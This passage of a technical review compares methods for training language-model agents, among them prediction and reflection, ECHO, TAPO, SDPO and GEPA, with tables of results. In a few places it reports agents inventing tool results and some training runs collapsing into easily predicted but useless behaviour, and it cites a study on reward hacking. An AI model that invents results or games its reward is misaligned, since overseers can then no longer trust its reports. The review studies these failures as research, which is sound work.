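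In the invoicing example, a model that hasn't opened the file can't reliably predict that `parse_date` is missing. But it can learn how often edits to unread files lead to a missing-name error. If 30 per cent of such edits in its data do, the loss is lowest when the model gives that error a probability of 0.3.

The other use is reflection. The model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all the resulting states, and writes an explanation, cᵢʲ, of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the original state alone:

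L(reflection) = −Σ log p(cᵢʲ, aᵢ | sᵢ)

In the paper's shopping example, a customer has a budget of $20, and the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt instead of a $30 red one. With prediction, the model would learn to describe the page each click opens. With reflection, it writes that the red shirt is over budget while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget, then trains on that explanation followed by the expert's click. The lesson, to check the customer's constraints before choosing, also applies to other products.

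### How much did this add to imitation?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, giving each method the same number of updates as imitation. Both outperformed imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are success rates, except for question answering, where partly correct answers earn partial credit.

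| Environment | Imitation | Prediction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Question answering with search (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
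| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Prediction helped most in WebShop, a simulated shop whose pages respond predictably to clicks. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate there from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. Reflection helped most in travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints at once.

On WebArena-Lite, none of the three models completed more than 8.5 per cent of the tasks. The gain in the table, from 8 to 14 of 165 tasks, is small enough that chance may account for much of it. Models of 70 and 72 billion parameters also improved with prediction, but the better one completed only 17.6 per cent.

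The observed next states seem to matter for reflection. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on the explanations lowered its WebShop success rate to 25.0 per cent, well below the rate for plain imitation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to invented facts in the explanations.

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred option in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The expert's action was always preferred and the model's alternative rejected. Training collapsed within tens of updates. The best versions saved before the collapse scored 53.1 per cent in WebShop and 82.8 per cent in ALFWorld, better than imitation but worse than prediction or reflection.

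DPO assumes that every alternative to the expert's action is worse, which is doubtful. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two books on a bed, and the expert picks up book 3 from a desk that also holds books 1 and 2. Picking up book 1 would be just as good, but DPO would train the model against it. Reflection makes the same assumption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per state, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that led to success. Prediction avoids this problem because it doesn't rank the actions, and it generally improved as the number of alternatives grew.

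Both methods can partly replace demonstrations. With an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, they did better than imitation with all of them, and in ALFWorld half were enough. But they need many more actions in the environment. The full ALFWorld data contain 21,031 expert actions, and prediction added eight alternatives to each. The agent also has to be able to return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulated shop but harder in a real one, where trying the "Buy Now" button would place an order.

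### Does the gain survive training on rewards?

If an environment does have a reward, developers can train on it afterwards, and this might make the earlier stage unnecessary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore ran GRPO from each starting point with identical settings. The results for WebShop with the 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Starting point | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
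| Untrained on the task | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Imitation | 41.8 | 82.0 |
| Prediction, then imitation | 60.2 | 92.2 |
| Reflection | 52.7 | 89.8 |

Prediction's lead over imitation shrank from 18.4 to 10.2 points. In ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at 93.8 per cent when it started from imitation, 97.7 per cent from prediction and 98.5 per cent from reflection.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that prediction and reflection never lost their lead over imitation, but their detailed results contain an exception. On MuSiQue, which supplied the training questions for the search tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 47.7 when it started from imitation, 45.9 from prediction and 46.5 from reflection. Prediction and reflection did better on average only when the average included question sets that the model hadn't trained on.

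### Predicting tool output during reinforcement learning

Several systems from 2026 train on rewards and predictions together. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, work with agents that type commands into a terminal. They add a prediction loss on the terminal's output to the GRPO loss on the agent's actions:

L = L(GRPO) + λ · L(prediction), with λ = 0.05

Training an agent to predict tool outputs needs no extra rollouts and almost no extra computation, because the trainer already runs the model over the whole transcript. The agent can also learn when every attempt in a group fails, because each file listing and error message is still text to predict.

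The weight λ has to be small. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into behaviour that produced easily predicted output and accomplished nothing.

ECHO made the models better at predicting terminal output. On another model's transcripts for tasks similar to the training tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the probability it assigned to the correct token rose from about 0.75 to about 0.93. GRPO alone barely changed the loss.

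*TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training on rewards and training on predictions instead of adding the two losses. In its best setting, an update on predicting the next page or observation follows every fourth update on rewards. Stopping the predictions after the first 40 steps lost about half the gain, so the later prediction updates also help. TAPO slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 59.1 per cent before training, 57.9 after GRPO and 56.5 after TAPO.

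An independent test of ECHO had less encouraging results. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) reran ECHO on models first trained on 50,000 expert demonstrations. The table compares success in a single attempt with and without prediction. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks.

| Method and starting model | Test | GRPO alone (%) | With prediction (%) |
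|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO, 8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| ECHO, 14B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| ECHO, 8B after demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ECHO rerun, 4B after demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| ECHO rerun, 8B after demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| TAPO, 1.5B | WebShop | 56.8 | 66.2 |
| TAPO, 7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 73.7 |

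ECHO roughly doubled the success rate of models that hadn't been trained on demonstrations, although for the 8-billion-parameter model this meant going from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts. For models that had been trained on demonstrations, it made little difference in two cases and did harm in the third. Models may already learn from demonstrations much of what they would learn from prediction, such as which commands reveal useful information. But this can't be the full explanation, because Shrivastava and colleagues' demonstration-trained model gained almost 10 points on tasks similar to its training tasks.

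Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' own method introduces prediction earlier. The model learns to predict the terminal output in demonstrations while it learns from them, and is then trained with ordinary GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised single-attempt success after GRPO from 5.6 to 7.2 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered single-attempt success from 12.3 to 11.0 per cent but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6 to 27.0 per cent. The model kept more variety in the later parts of its commands, such as file paths and options. Variety helps when an agent can try many times and a test identifies a successful attempt, but a user's request gets only one attempt.

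### Which parts of a next state are worth predicting?

A web page or search result contains a lot of text that doesn't affect the next decision. Predicting retrieved documents word for word worked poorly, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues had the model summarise search results and web pages and then predict the summaries.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, select parts of the original text instead. They split an observation into sentences or page elements and show the model one piece at a time. Each piece c gets a score based on how likely it makes the response u that the agent went on to give:

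score(c) = (1/|u|) · log π(u | h, a, c)

Here |u| is the number of tokens in the response, h is the history and a is the action. The model trains to predict only the pieces that score well above the average for their observation. In the invoicing example, the line of the error trace that names `parse_date` would probably score high if the agent then searched for that function, while the line showing the time of the test run would not. But the filter depends on what the agent did next, so it would discard an important line that the agent overlooked.

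Ran and colleagues report steadier gains than with ECHO, which sometimes did worse than reward training alone in their experiments. Selecting which text to predict may matter less for terminal output. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues removed repeated lines and other routine text from the prediction targets, single-attempt success before GRPO was 7.2 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the full output. The difference was within the margin of error.

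*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, tells developers never to train an agent on tool outputs during fine-tuning, because the agent may learn to invent a result instead of calling the tool. Software that stops the model after each command to run the command reduces this risk, but the model could still make up results in its reasoning or final answer. TAPO gives the model separate instructions for acting and predicting, which reduces the overlap between them. Success rates alone don't show how often an agent invents results, so developers need to measure this directly.

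### Do the predictions have to be right?

If agents improve because they learn how the world works, training them on wrong outcomes should remove the gain. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* with a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. In one version, the model predicted the next observation and received a reward based on how closely its prediction matched the real one. In a second, the reward compared the prediction with an observation from an unrelated step, and in a third, a coin flip determined the reward. None of the versions used demonstrations or rewards for completing tasks.

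| Reward | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks solved in one attempt (%) | Tasks solved within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| Match with the true observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Match with an unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on unrelated observations kept about nine tenths of the single-attempt gain, even though it made the model much worse at predicting. In these tests, the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions. Without the list, training on true observations did worst, at 9.0 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for unrelated observations and 14.3 per cent for the coin flip.

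Much of the improvement probably came from the agent producing more valid actions and getting stuck in fewer loops. Before training, 63 per cent of the agent's steps failed to produce a valid action, and a quarter were part of a repeated loop. After any of the three kinds of training, fewer than 20 per cent of steps failed and fewer than 4 per cent were in loops. A random reward favours no behaviour on average, so these changes must be side effects of the training procedure.

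This doesn't invalidate the results of early experience, ECHO or TAPO. Their baselines also trained on demonstrations or task rewards, so they could already have learned valid actions. But improved task performance together with better predictions is weak evidence that one caused the other. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues did train on mismatched outputs. When they took the outputs from other demonstrations, single-attempt success before GRPO fell from 7.9 to 3.7 per cent. With unrelated system logs, which the model could easily tell apart from real outputs, it stayed at 7.9. Plausible but wrong outcomes can therefore do harm, but these tests don't show that correct ones helped.

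### What prediction leaves out

The prediction loss compares an expected result with the actual one and has no term for what anyone wanted. Suppose an agent deletes all the old invoices in a folder. The next state is an empty folder, and the loss is the same whether the user wanted to free up space or needed the invoices for a tax inspection.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trained one model only to predict terminal output, and it solved none of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A second model, which first learned the expert's actions and then trained only on outputs, also solved none. Both models may have become less likely to issue commands, so these failures don't show that the lack of a goal was the cause.

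Shrivastava and colleagues had more success with a model already trained for 500 updates with ECHO, including its rewards. They then switched off the rewards and trained the model on prediction alone for up to 100 updates. At the best point in each run, success was 3.8 points higher on tasks like those in training, 10.0 and 5.2 points higher on two less familiar sets, and 3.9 points lower on a fourth set. For the less familiar sets, they kept only rollouts in which every tool call was valid, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict its own errors. So prediction can improve an agent that already pursues the right goals, at least where the output is closely tied to its actions.

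Early experience uses no reward itself, but it takes its goals from demonstrations, and rewards for success helped select many of these. For customer service, websites and question answering, the researchers kept only demonstrations that had completed the task or reached the right answer.

Reflection relies on the expert even more heavily. The model must justify whichever action the prompt identifies as the expert's, even if that action was a mistake. Some human shoppers in the WebShop demonstrations had taken poor steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore used only tasks that could be completed in fewer than 15 steps, which left 6,235 reflections from 15,464 expert actions.

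Training an agent to predict users' replies has the same limitation. A coding agent might learn to give a high probability to "you should have checked the file first" whenever it edits a file without reading it, and still make just as many of those edits. It would need a reward, a demonstration or a stated goal to make it avoid the complaints it can predict.

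## Does this need less data than training on rewards?

Early experience needed fewer demonstrations than imitation but many more actions in the environment. Other methods make similar trades, so anyone who says that a method needs less data has to say which kind. Five costs matter most:

- Attempts at a task. These are cheap if a program can rerun the task, and expensive if each one calls a paid service.
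- Conversations with users, which nobody can repeat.
- Human labels, such as comparisons and written corrections.
- Calls to a judge, or to another model that reads the attempts.
- Computing time, which depends on the length of the attempts as well as their number.

OpenClaw-RL reduces the need for human labels by relying on calls to a judge model, whereas GRPO with a test suite needs fewer of those calls but more attempts.

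### The information argument

The main theoretical reason to expect savings is that a pass-or-fail result contains very little information. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to exactly 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 5 per cent it is 0.29 bits, because another failure is hardly news.

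In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The lab also tried LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When trained on rewards, the smallest version learned as well as the full model did, with only 3 million trainable weights. Supervised learning has a target for every token, so the lab estimates that it supplies about 1,000 times more information per token than rewards do when attempts are thousands of tokens long.

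A correction can also carry many bits. If an error trace points to line 41 of a 128-line file, and every line was equally likely to fail, the line number carries 7 bits. A timestamp accurate to the second can add as many as 16 more bits, but none of them helps the agent write better code. How much an agent can learn therefore depends on whether the information is relevant and whether the model can use it, not just on the number of bits.

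*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, explains why reward training works much better than the bit count suggests. With rewards, models can improve markedly within ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, although it provides a target for every token. The essay attributes this to relevance, because everything in the reward concerns success, while most of the per-token targets concern wording that doesn't affect the result.

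The essay compares rewards with imitation, not with corrections. A user's correction is usually about the task, so it should contain less irrelevant material than a complete text to imitate. But a self-teacher re-rates every token of an answer, and some of its ratings may reflect the correction's phrasing more than its content.

### Attempts and computing time

SDPO's result on LiveCodeBench v6 is the clearest example of learning from fewer attempts. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after training with GRPO and 48.8 per cent after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tried two other reward-based algorithms, which reached 40.1 and 41.2 per cent, so SDPO's lead isn't due to a weakness particular to GRPO.

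Each SDPO update used 32 problems with eight attempts at each, so 80 updates came to 20,480 attempts at 131 problems, or about 156 per problem. A quarter of that is still 39 attempts per problem, which is practical with a test suite but not with a user.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared the methods on four sets of science questions and a tool-calling task, this time testing the models on questions they hadn't practised. Each method had five hours on four graphics processors. The table gives the best accuracy each reached, in per cent.

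| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO finished ahead of GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons. GRPO finished ahead in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3. SDPO's average lead is 3.3 points, but it falls to 1.0 point without chemistry with Olmo3, where SDPO led by 23.3 points. That gap shrank to 12.3 points when Hübotter and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each model and task.

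In these tests, the self-teacher was given only a successful attempt from the same group, if there was one, and no error messages. Both methods therefore had the same attempts and the same pass-or-fail results, so SDPO's lead can't come from richer feedback. SDPO used the text of a successful attempt to evaluate the words of a failed one, while GRPO used only the scores.

In biology, SDPO learned faster than standard GRPO at first but ended lower. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO had reached 50.6 per cent after an hour, while standard GRPO had reached 35.1. But a second version of GRPO had reached 49.8 per cent by then, though it got no further. Like SDPO, that version made one update per batch and used a learning rate ten times that of the standard GRPO runs. Some of SDPO's early speed may therefore come from these settings and not from self-distillation.

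Savings in time can also differ from savings in attempts. SDPO rates each answer a second time, which adds a little computing time per attempt. But generating text is the slow part, and SDPO's answers were much shorter. With Qwen3-8B, they averaged 256 tokens, compared with 821 for the one-update version of GRPO. In chemistry with Olmo3, SDPO took 50 minutes to match the score GRPO reached in five hours. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as more efficient reasoning, though a study from October 2026 disputes self-distillation's gains.

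Learning from feedback saves less data with small models, which may misread the feedback. On the programming problems, SDPO only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models but clearly outperformed it with the largest one tested, which had 8 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues expect even larger models to gain more, but they didn't test any.

### Searching for one solution

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to try to solve hard programming problems one at a time. GRPO can't help here, because it learns nothing until an attempt succeeds. They compared SDPO with two methods that don't change the model's weights. The first samples independent answers until one passes the test. The second keeps feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, dropping the oldest when space runs out.

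On the nine hardest problems, the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of producing a correct answer in 64 independent attempts. SDPO reached a 22 per cent chance of finding a solution with about a third as many attempts as either independent sampling or putting feedback in the prompt. After 2,750 attempts, the chance was 53.2 per cent with SDPO, 41.5 per cent with independent sampling and 35.6 per cent with feedback in the prompt.

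The threefold saving applies only at that one point. Across all 19 problems in the test, SDPO found its first solution after an average of 894 attempts, 22 per cent fewer than the 1,145 that independent sampling needed. These averages count an unsuccessful search as 2,750 attempts, so they may understate SDPO's advantage on problems that sampling failed to solve. Results varied widely by problem. SDPO needed 24 attempts on one problem where sampling needed 327, but 280 on another where sampling needed 134, and it was clearly slower than sampling on seven of the 19.

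Keeping the feedback in the prompt was faster than SDPO on eight problems, including several that needed only about 100 attempts. On the 19 problems, the prompt filled up after 837 attempts on average, which may be why this method fell behind in longer searches. Changing the weights may therefore be worthwhile mainly when there is more feedback than a prompt can hold.

### Conversations with simulated users

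In a conversation, the number of sessions matters more than the number of attempts, because each unsatisfactory answer wastes the user's time. OpenClaw-RL measures how many sessions an assistant built on Qwen3-4B needs before it gives an acceptable first answer in three sessions in a row. Qwen3-32B simulated the users, who were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school mathematics.

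Wang and colleagues trained one assistant on all three users together and a separate assistant for each user. They compared these with Mem0 and Cognee, two memory systems that store information from past conversations and add it to later prompts. The table shows the number of sessions needed, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Together, average | Separately, average | Separately, student | Separately, teaching assistant | Separately, teacher |
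|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 | 34.6 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 15.0 |

When the users shared an assistant, the combined method needed about four fewer sessions per user than Mem0. When each user had their own assistant, the two methods did equally well on average, but Mem0 did much better for the student.

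Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three users' preferences are related. Another explanation is that three users produce training data faster than one. The system updates the weights after a fixed number of turns, so a shared assistant is updated more often per user session. If the users worked at the same pace, the shared assistant had data from about 31 sessions by the time each user had completed 10.3. The conditions were also easy for sharing, because each user brought a different kind of task and the request therefore indicated which style to use. Two teachers who wanted opposite styles for the same task would have pulled the same weights in opposite directions, while a memory system could keep separate notes for each.

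The memory systems' results are surprisingly poor. Each preference fits in a sentence, such as "don't use bold text or numbered lists". If a system recorded that sentence in the first session and the model followed it, the assistant would pass in the fourth. But Mem0 took more than 13 sessions for every user. Either it often failed to store or retrieve the preference, or the small model often didn't follow it. A better memory system, or a model that follows instructions more reliably, might therefore easily beat the combined method.

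The measure itself is also noisy. If an assistant never learned anything and gave an acceptable first answer with probability p, the expected number of sessions until three successes in a row would be

(1 − p³) / (p³ · (1 − p))

At p = 0.5, this is 14 sessions, about the same as several results in the table. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an assistant that learns nothing, so it is hard to tell how much of each figure reflects learning. Their examples of answers before training suggest that the assistant often started well short of what the users wanted, which would make luck a less likely explanation. The table also doesn't show how much the five trials varied, so small differences in it mean little.

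The test covers only style, so a long enough grading comment passes even if the grading is wrong. The session counts also leave out the computing needed for training. The combined method used eight graphics processors, while a memory system needs no training hardware but makes every later prompt longer.

The paper also describes the student in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the student wants to avoid appearing to rely on AI. In the appendix, the instructions for the simulated student describe someone who wants to learn the method, and they forbid asking the assistant to hide its help. A student following those instructions would complain about missing steps or formal language, but not necessarily about bold text. The student results are the hardest to interpret because it is unclear which version produced the published figures.

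### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Verbal feedback can also improve an agent through its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that searches for better prompts in four steps:

1. GEPA takes a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a simple one, and runs the agent with it on a few training tasks.
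2. A language model reads the attempts, their scores and any feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a separate validation set.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many.

The fourth step keeps prompts that are mediocre overall but unusually good at something. The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task.

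| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
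| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the full search there used 3,593, and GRPO was easy to beat because it ended slightly below the untrained model. The difference looks even larger if only training rollouts are counted, because GEPA used most of its rollouts to test prompts on the validation set. It needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

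GEPA uses verbal feedback to change the prompt, while GRPO uses only scores and changes the weights. These comparisons therefore can't show whether GEPA needs less data because of the feedback or because it leaves the weights alone. The results also depend on the task. In document search, a few sentences of advice can help a lot, such as an instruction to look for what the first search missed. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, which probably depends more on skill than on instructions.

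*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning, then tests the trained weights and the improved prompts separately and together. On a harder version of HoVer, the new weights alone reached 11.6 per cent and the new prompts alone 10.6, but together they reached 21.2. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent came from the weights.

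The combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone with a third as many weight updates on HoVer and on a task of predicting a program's output, and with about 70 per cent as many in mathematics. These figures don't include the attempts generated by the prompt search that the method runs before every six updates.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested the model on a puzzle about finding a path through a network, which it almost never solved at first. Reinforcement learning alone made hardly any progress for about 250 updates. With GEPA, the first rewards appeared after about 50 updates, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong and the prompt search could use it before any attempt had succeeded. Reinforcement learning could then use those few successes to improve the model.

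*GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference between GEPA's selection rule and revising the best prompt so far, although Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found that the rule doubled the gain. *GEPA-Curator* also used 800 to 5,000 rollouts per experiment, so prompt search still needs far more attempts than a single user could supply.

Optimizing a prompt can also fill it with lessons that are too specific to the training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized an agent's prompt on one set of terminal tasks and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through lessons named after individual tasks. Some of the text appeared to contain details of the training tasks, and the researchers found that what the agent learned on some tasks hurt its performance on others. The agent also has to process all 195 lines with every request, whereas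 a lesson stored in the weights adds nothing to the prompt.

But people can read a prompt, which makes such problems easier to find. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn to exploit flaws in their reward. A developer can delete a bad instruction from a prompt but has no comparably simple way to remove one lesson from a model's weights.

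## Do corrections teach the right lesson?

Learning from fewer attempts is only useful if the lesson still holds when the correction is gone. Self-distillation assumes that a model rates its own answer more accurately after seeing a correction, and that these ratings are suitable for training a model that hasn't seen it. In the second half of 2026, several studies tested these assumptions, mostly on mathematics and programming, and the results were often poor.

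### Shortcuts that depend on the answer

Suppose the coding agent's self-teacher is given the error trace and the name of the right function, `read_date`, and rates the agent's turn from the beginning. It assigns a lower probability to opening the file, because its prompt already contains what the file would reveal, and a higher probability to calling `read_date` straight away. The student learns to skip the check and write a function name from memory. In the next project the function has a different name, and the student has no error trace to copy it from.

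Researchers call this leakage of privileged information. Suppose the training data include ten projects that look identical from the user's request, each with a different function name, and that the self-teacher is certain of the right name each time. The student can't tell the projects apart, so the best it can do is give each name a probability of 0.1. The KL divergence of the self-teacher from the student is then log(10), or about 2.3, and further training can't reduce it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* traces this remainder to a quantity called mutual information:

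I(yₜ ; f | x, y<t) > 0

It measures how much the feedback f reveals about the next token yₜ beyond what the question x and the text so far reveal. According to *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student improves quickly at first, while the useful part of the updates dominates. Later, most of what remains is specific to each hidden answer, and the student starts to memorise which answer belongs to which question.

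The self-teacher can also discourage useful habits. In long reasoning, words such as "wait" and "maybe" often come before a change of approach. A model with the solution in its prompt rarely needs these words and rates them low, so the student learns to reconsider less often. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review the evidence for this in mathematics. They cite experiments by Simran Kaur and colleagues in which models that reason at length lost up to 17 per cent of their accuracy, while the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions.

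### Does the learning carry over to new problems?

SDPO's best-known result is its lead over GRPO in programming, which was measured on problems the model had trained on. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. They trained three models for 200 updates, with four runs per method. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

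| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, practised problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The model trained with SDPO wrote programs that passed tests it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned to solve the practised problems properly. But it had learned little that helped with other problems. It also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each practised problem than the model trained with GRPO, which suggests memorisation.

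The original result held up when training lasted about as long as it had for Hübotter and colleagues. After 80 updates, all three models did better on practised problems with SDPO than with GRPO. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 updates with the two Qwen models, but not with Olmo.

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time, four in science plus tool use, and tested it on all five. SDPO and GRPO produced almost the same accuracy in the subject used for training, averaging 66.1 and 67.0 per cent, up from 49.6. Training on a science subject with SDPO lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point. Training on tool use with SDPO instead raised accuracy in the other subjects by 0.9 points, but accuracy in tool use itself fell from 57.9 to 53.5 per cent. With GRPO, training on tool use lowered accuracy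 in the other subjects by 2.1 points and raised accuracy in tool use to 66.3 per cent.

These results conflict with Hübotter and colleagues' finding that SDPO damaged a model's other abilities less than GRPO did. Robert and Qader had already noted a similar conflict between earlier studies and left it unresolved. Training time may partly explain the conflict. In Adhinarta and colleagues' tests on materials science, physics and tool use, models trained with SDPO tended to reach their best accuracy outside the training subject early and then decline, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the damage.

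### Does the student learn from the solution?

In mathematics, researchers usually show the self-teacher a complete worked solution, a method Siyan Zhao and colleagues introduced as On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). In its usual form, OPSD also lets the self-teacher, but not the student, use the thinking mode of Qwen3 models, in which they reason at length before answering.

To separate the two advantages, Adhinarta and colleagues replaced the solution with one to a different problem, or removed it. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking switched off, which was 19.3 per cent before training.

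| What the self-teacher sees | Self-teacher's thinking on (%) | Self-teacher's thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The student learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off, and putting a solution in the prompt added nothing. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a solution did help, but a solution to the wrong problem helped just as much. Every trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 64.5 and 65.3 per cent with thinking on, compared with 63.1 before training.

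Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, reached the same conclusion using a partly different set of competitions. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter students' final scores were 15.2 and 8.6 points higher, respectively, when the self-teacher was given only the problem than when it was also given the solution. When self-teacher and student used the same mode, standard OPSD produced no lasting gain. However, Qiu and Agarwal also cite a comparison, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), in which the solution accounted for part of the improvement in some settings.

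### Comparing the direction of the updates

Test scores show where training ended up, but not whether the individual updates were pushing towards higher reward. Adhinarta and colleagues measured this too. Written out, a gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Let g be the direction a method proposes and ∇J the direction that raises reward on new problems fastest. A small step of size η along g then changes that reward by about

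J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η · ⟨∇J, g⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing this sum by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has two weights and ∇J is (3, 4). An update along (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96. An update along (4, −4) has a similarity of −0.14, so a small step in that direction slightly lowers the reward.

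Nobody can compute ∇J exactly for a language model, so Adhinarta and colleagues estimated it with GRPO's gradient on the problems they had kept out of training. They compared this estimate with the gradients that GRPO and SDPO produced on the training problems, all measured before any training. These are the results for programming:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 ± 0.01 | −0.17 ± 0.06 |
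| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 ± 0.04 | +0.01 ± 0.11 |
| Olmo3-7B | +0.42 ± 0.09 | +0.06 ± 0.03 |

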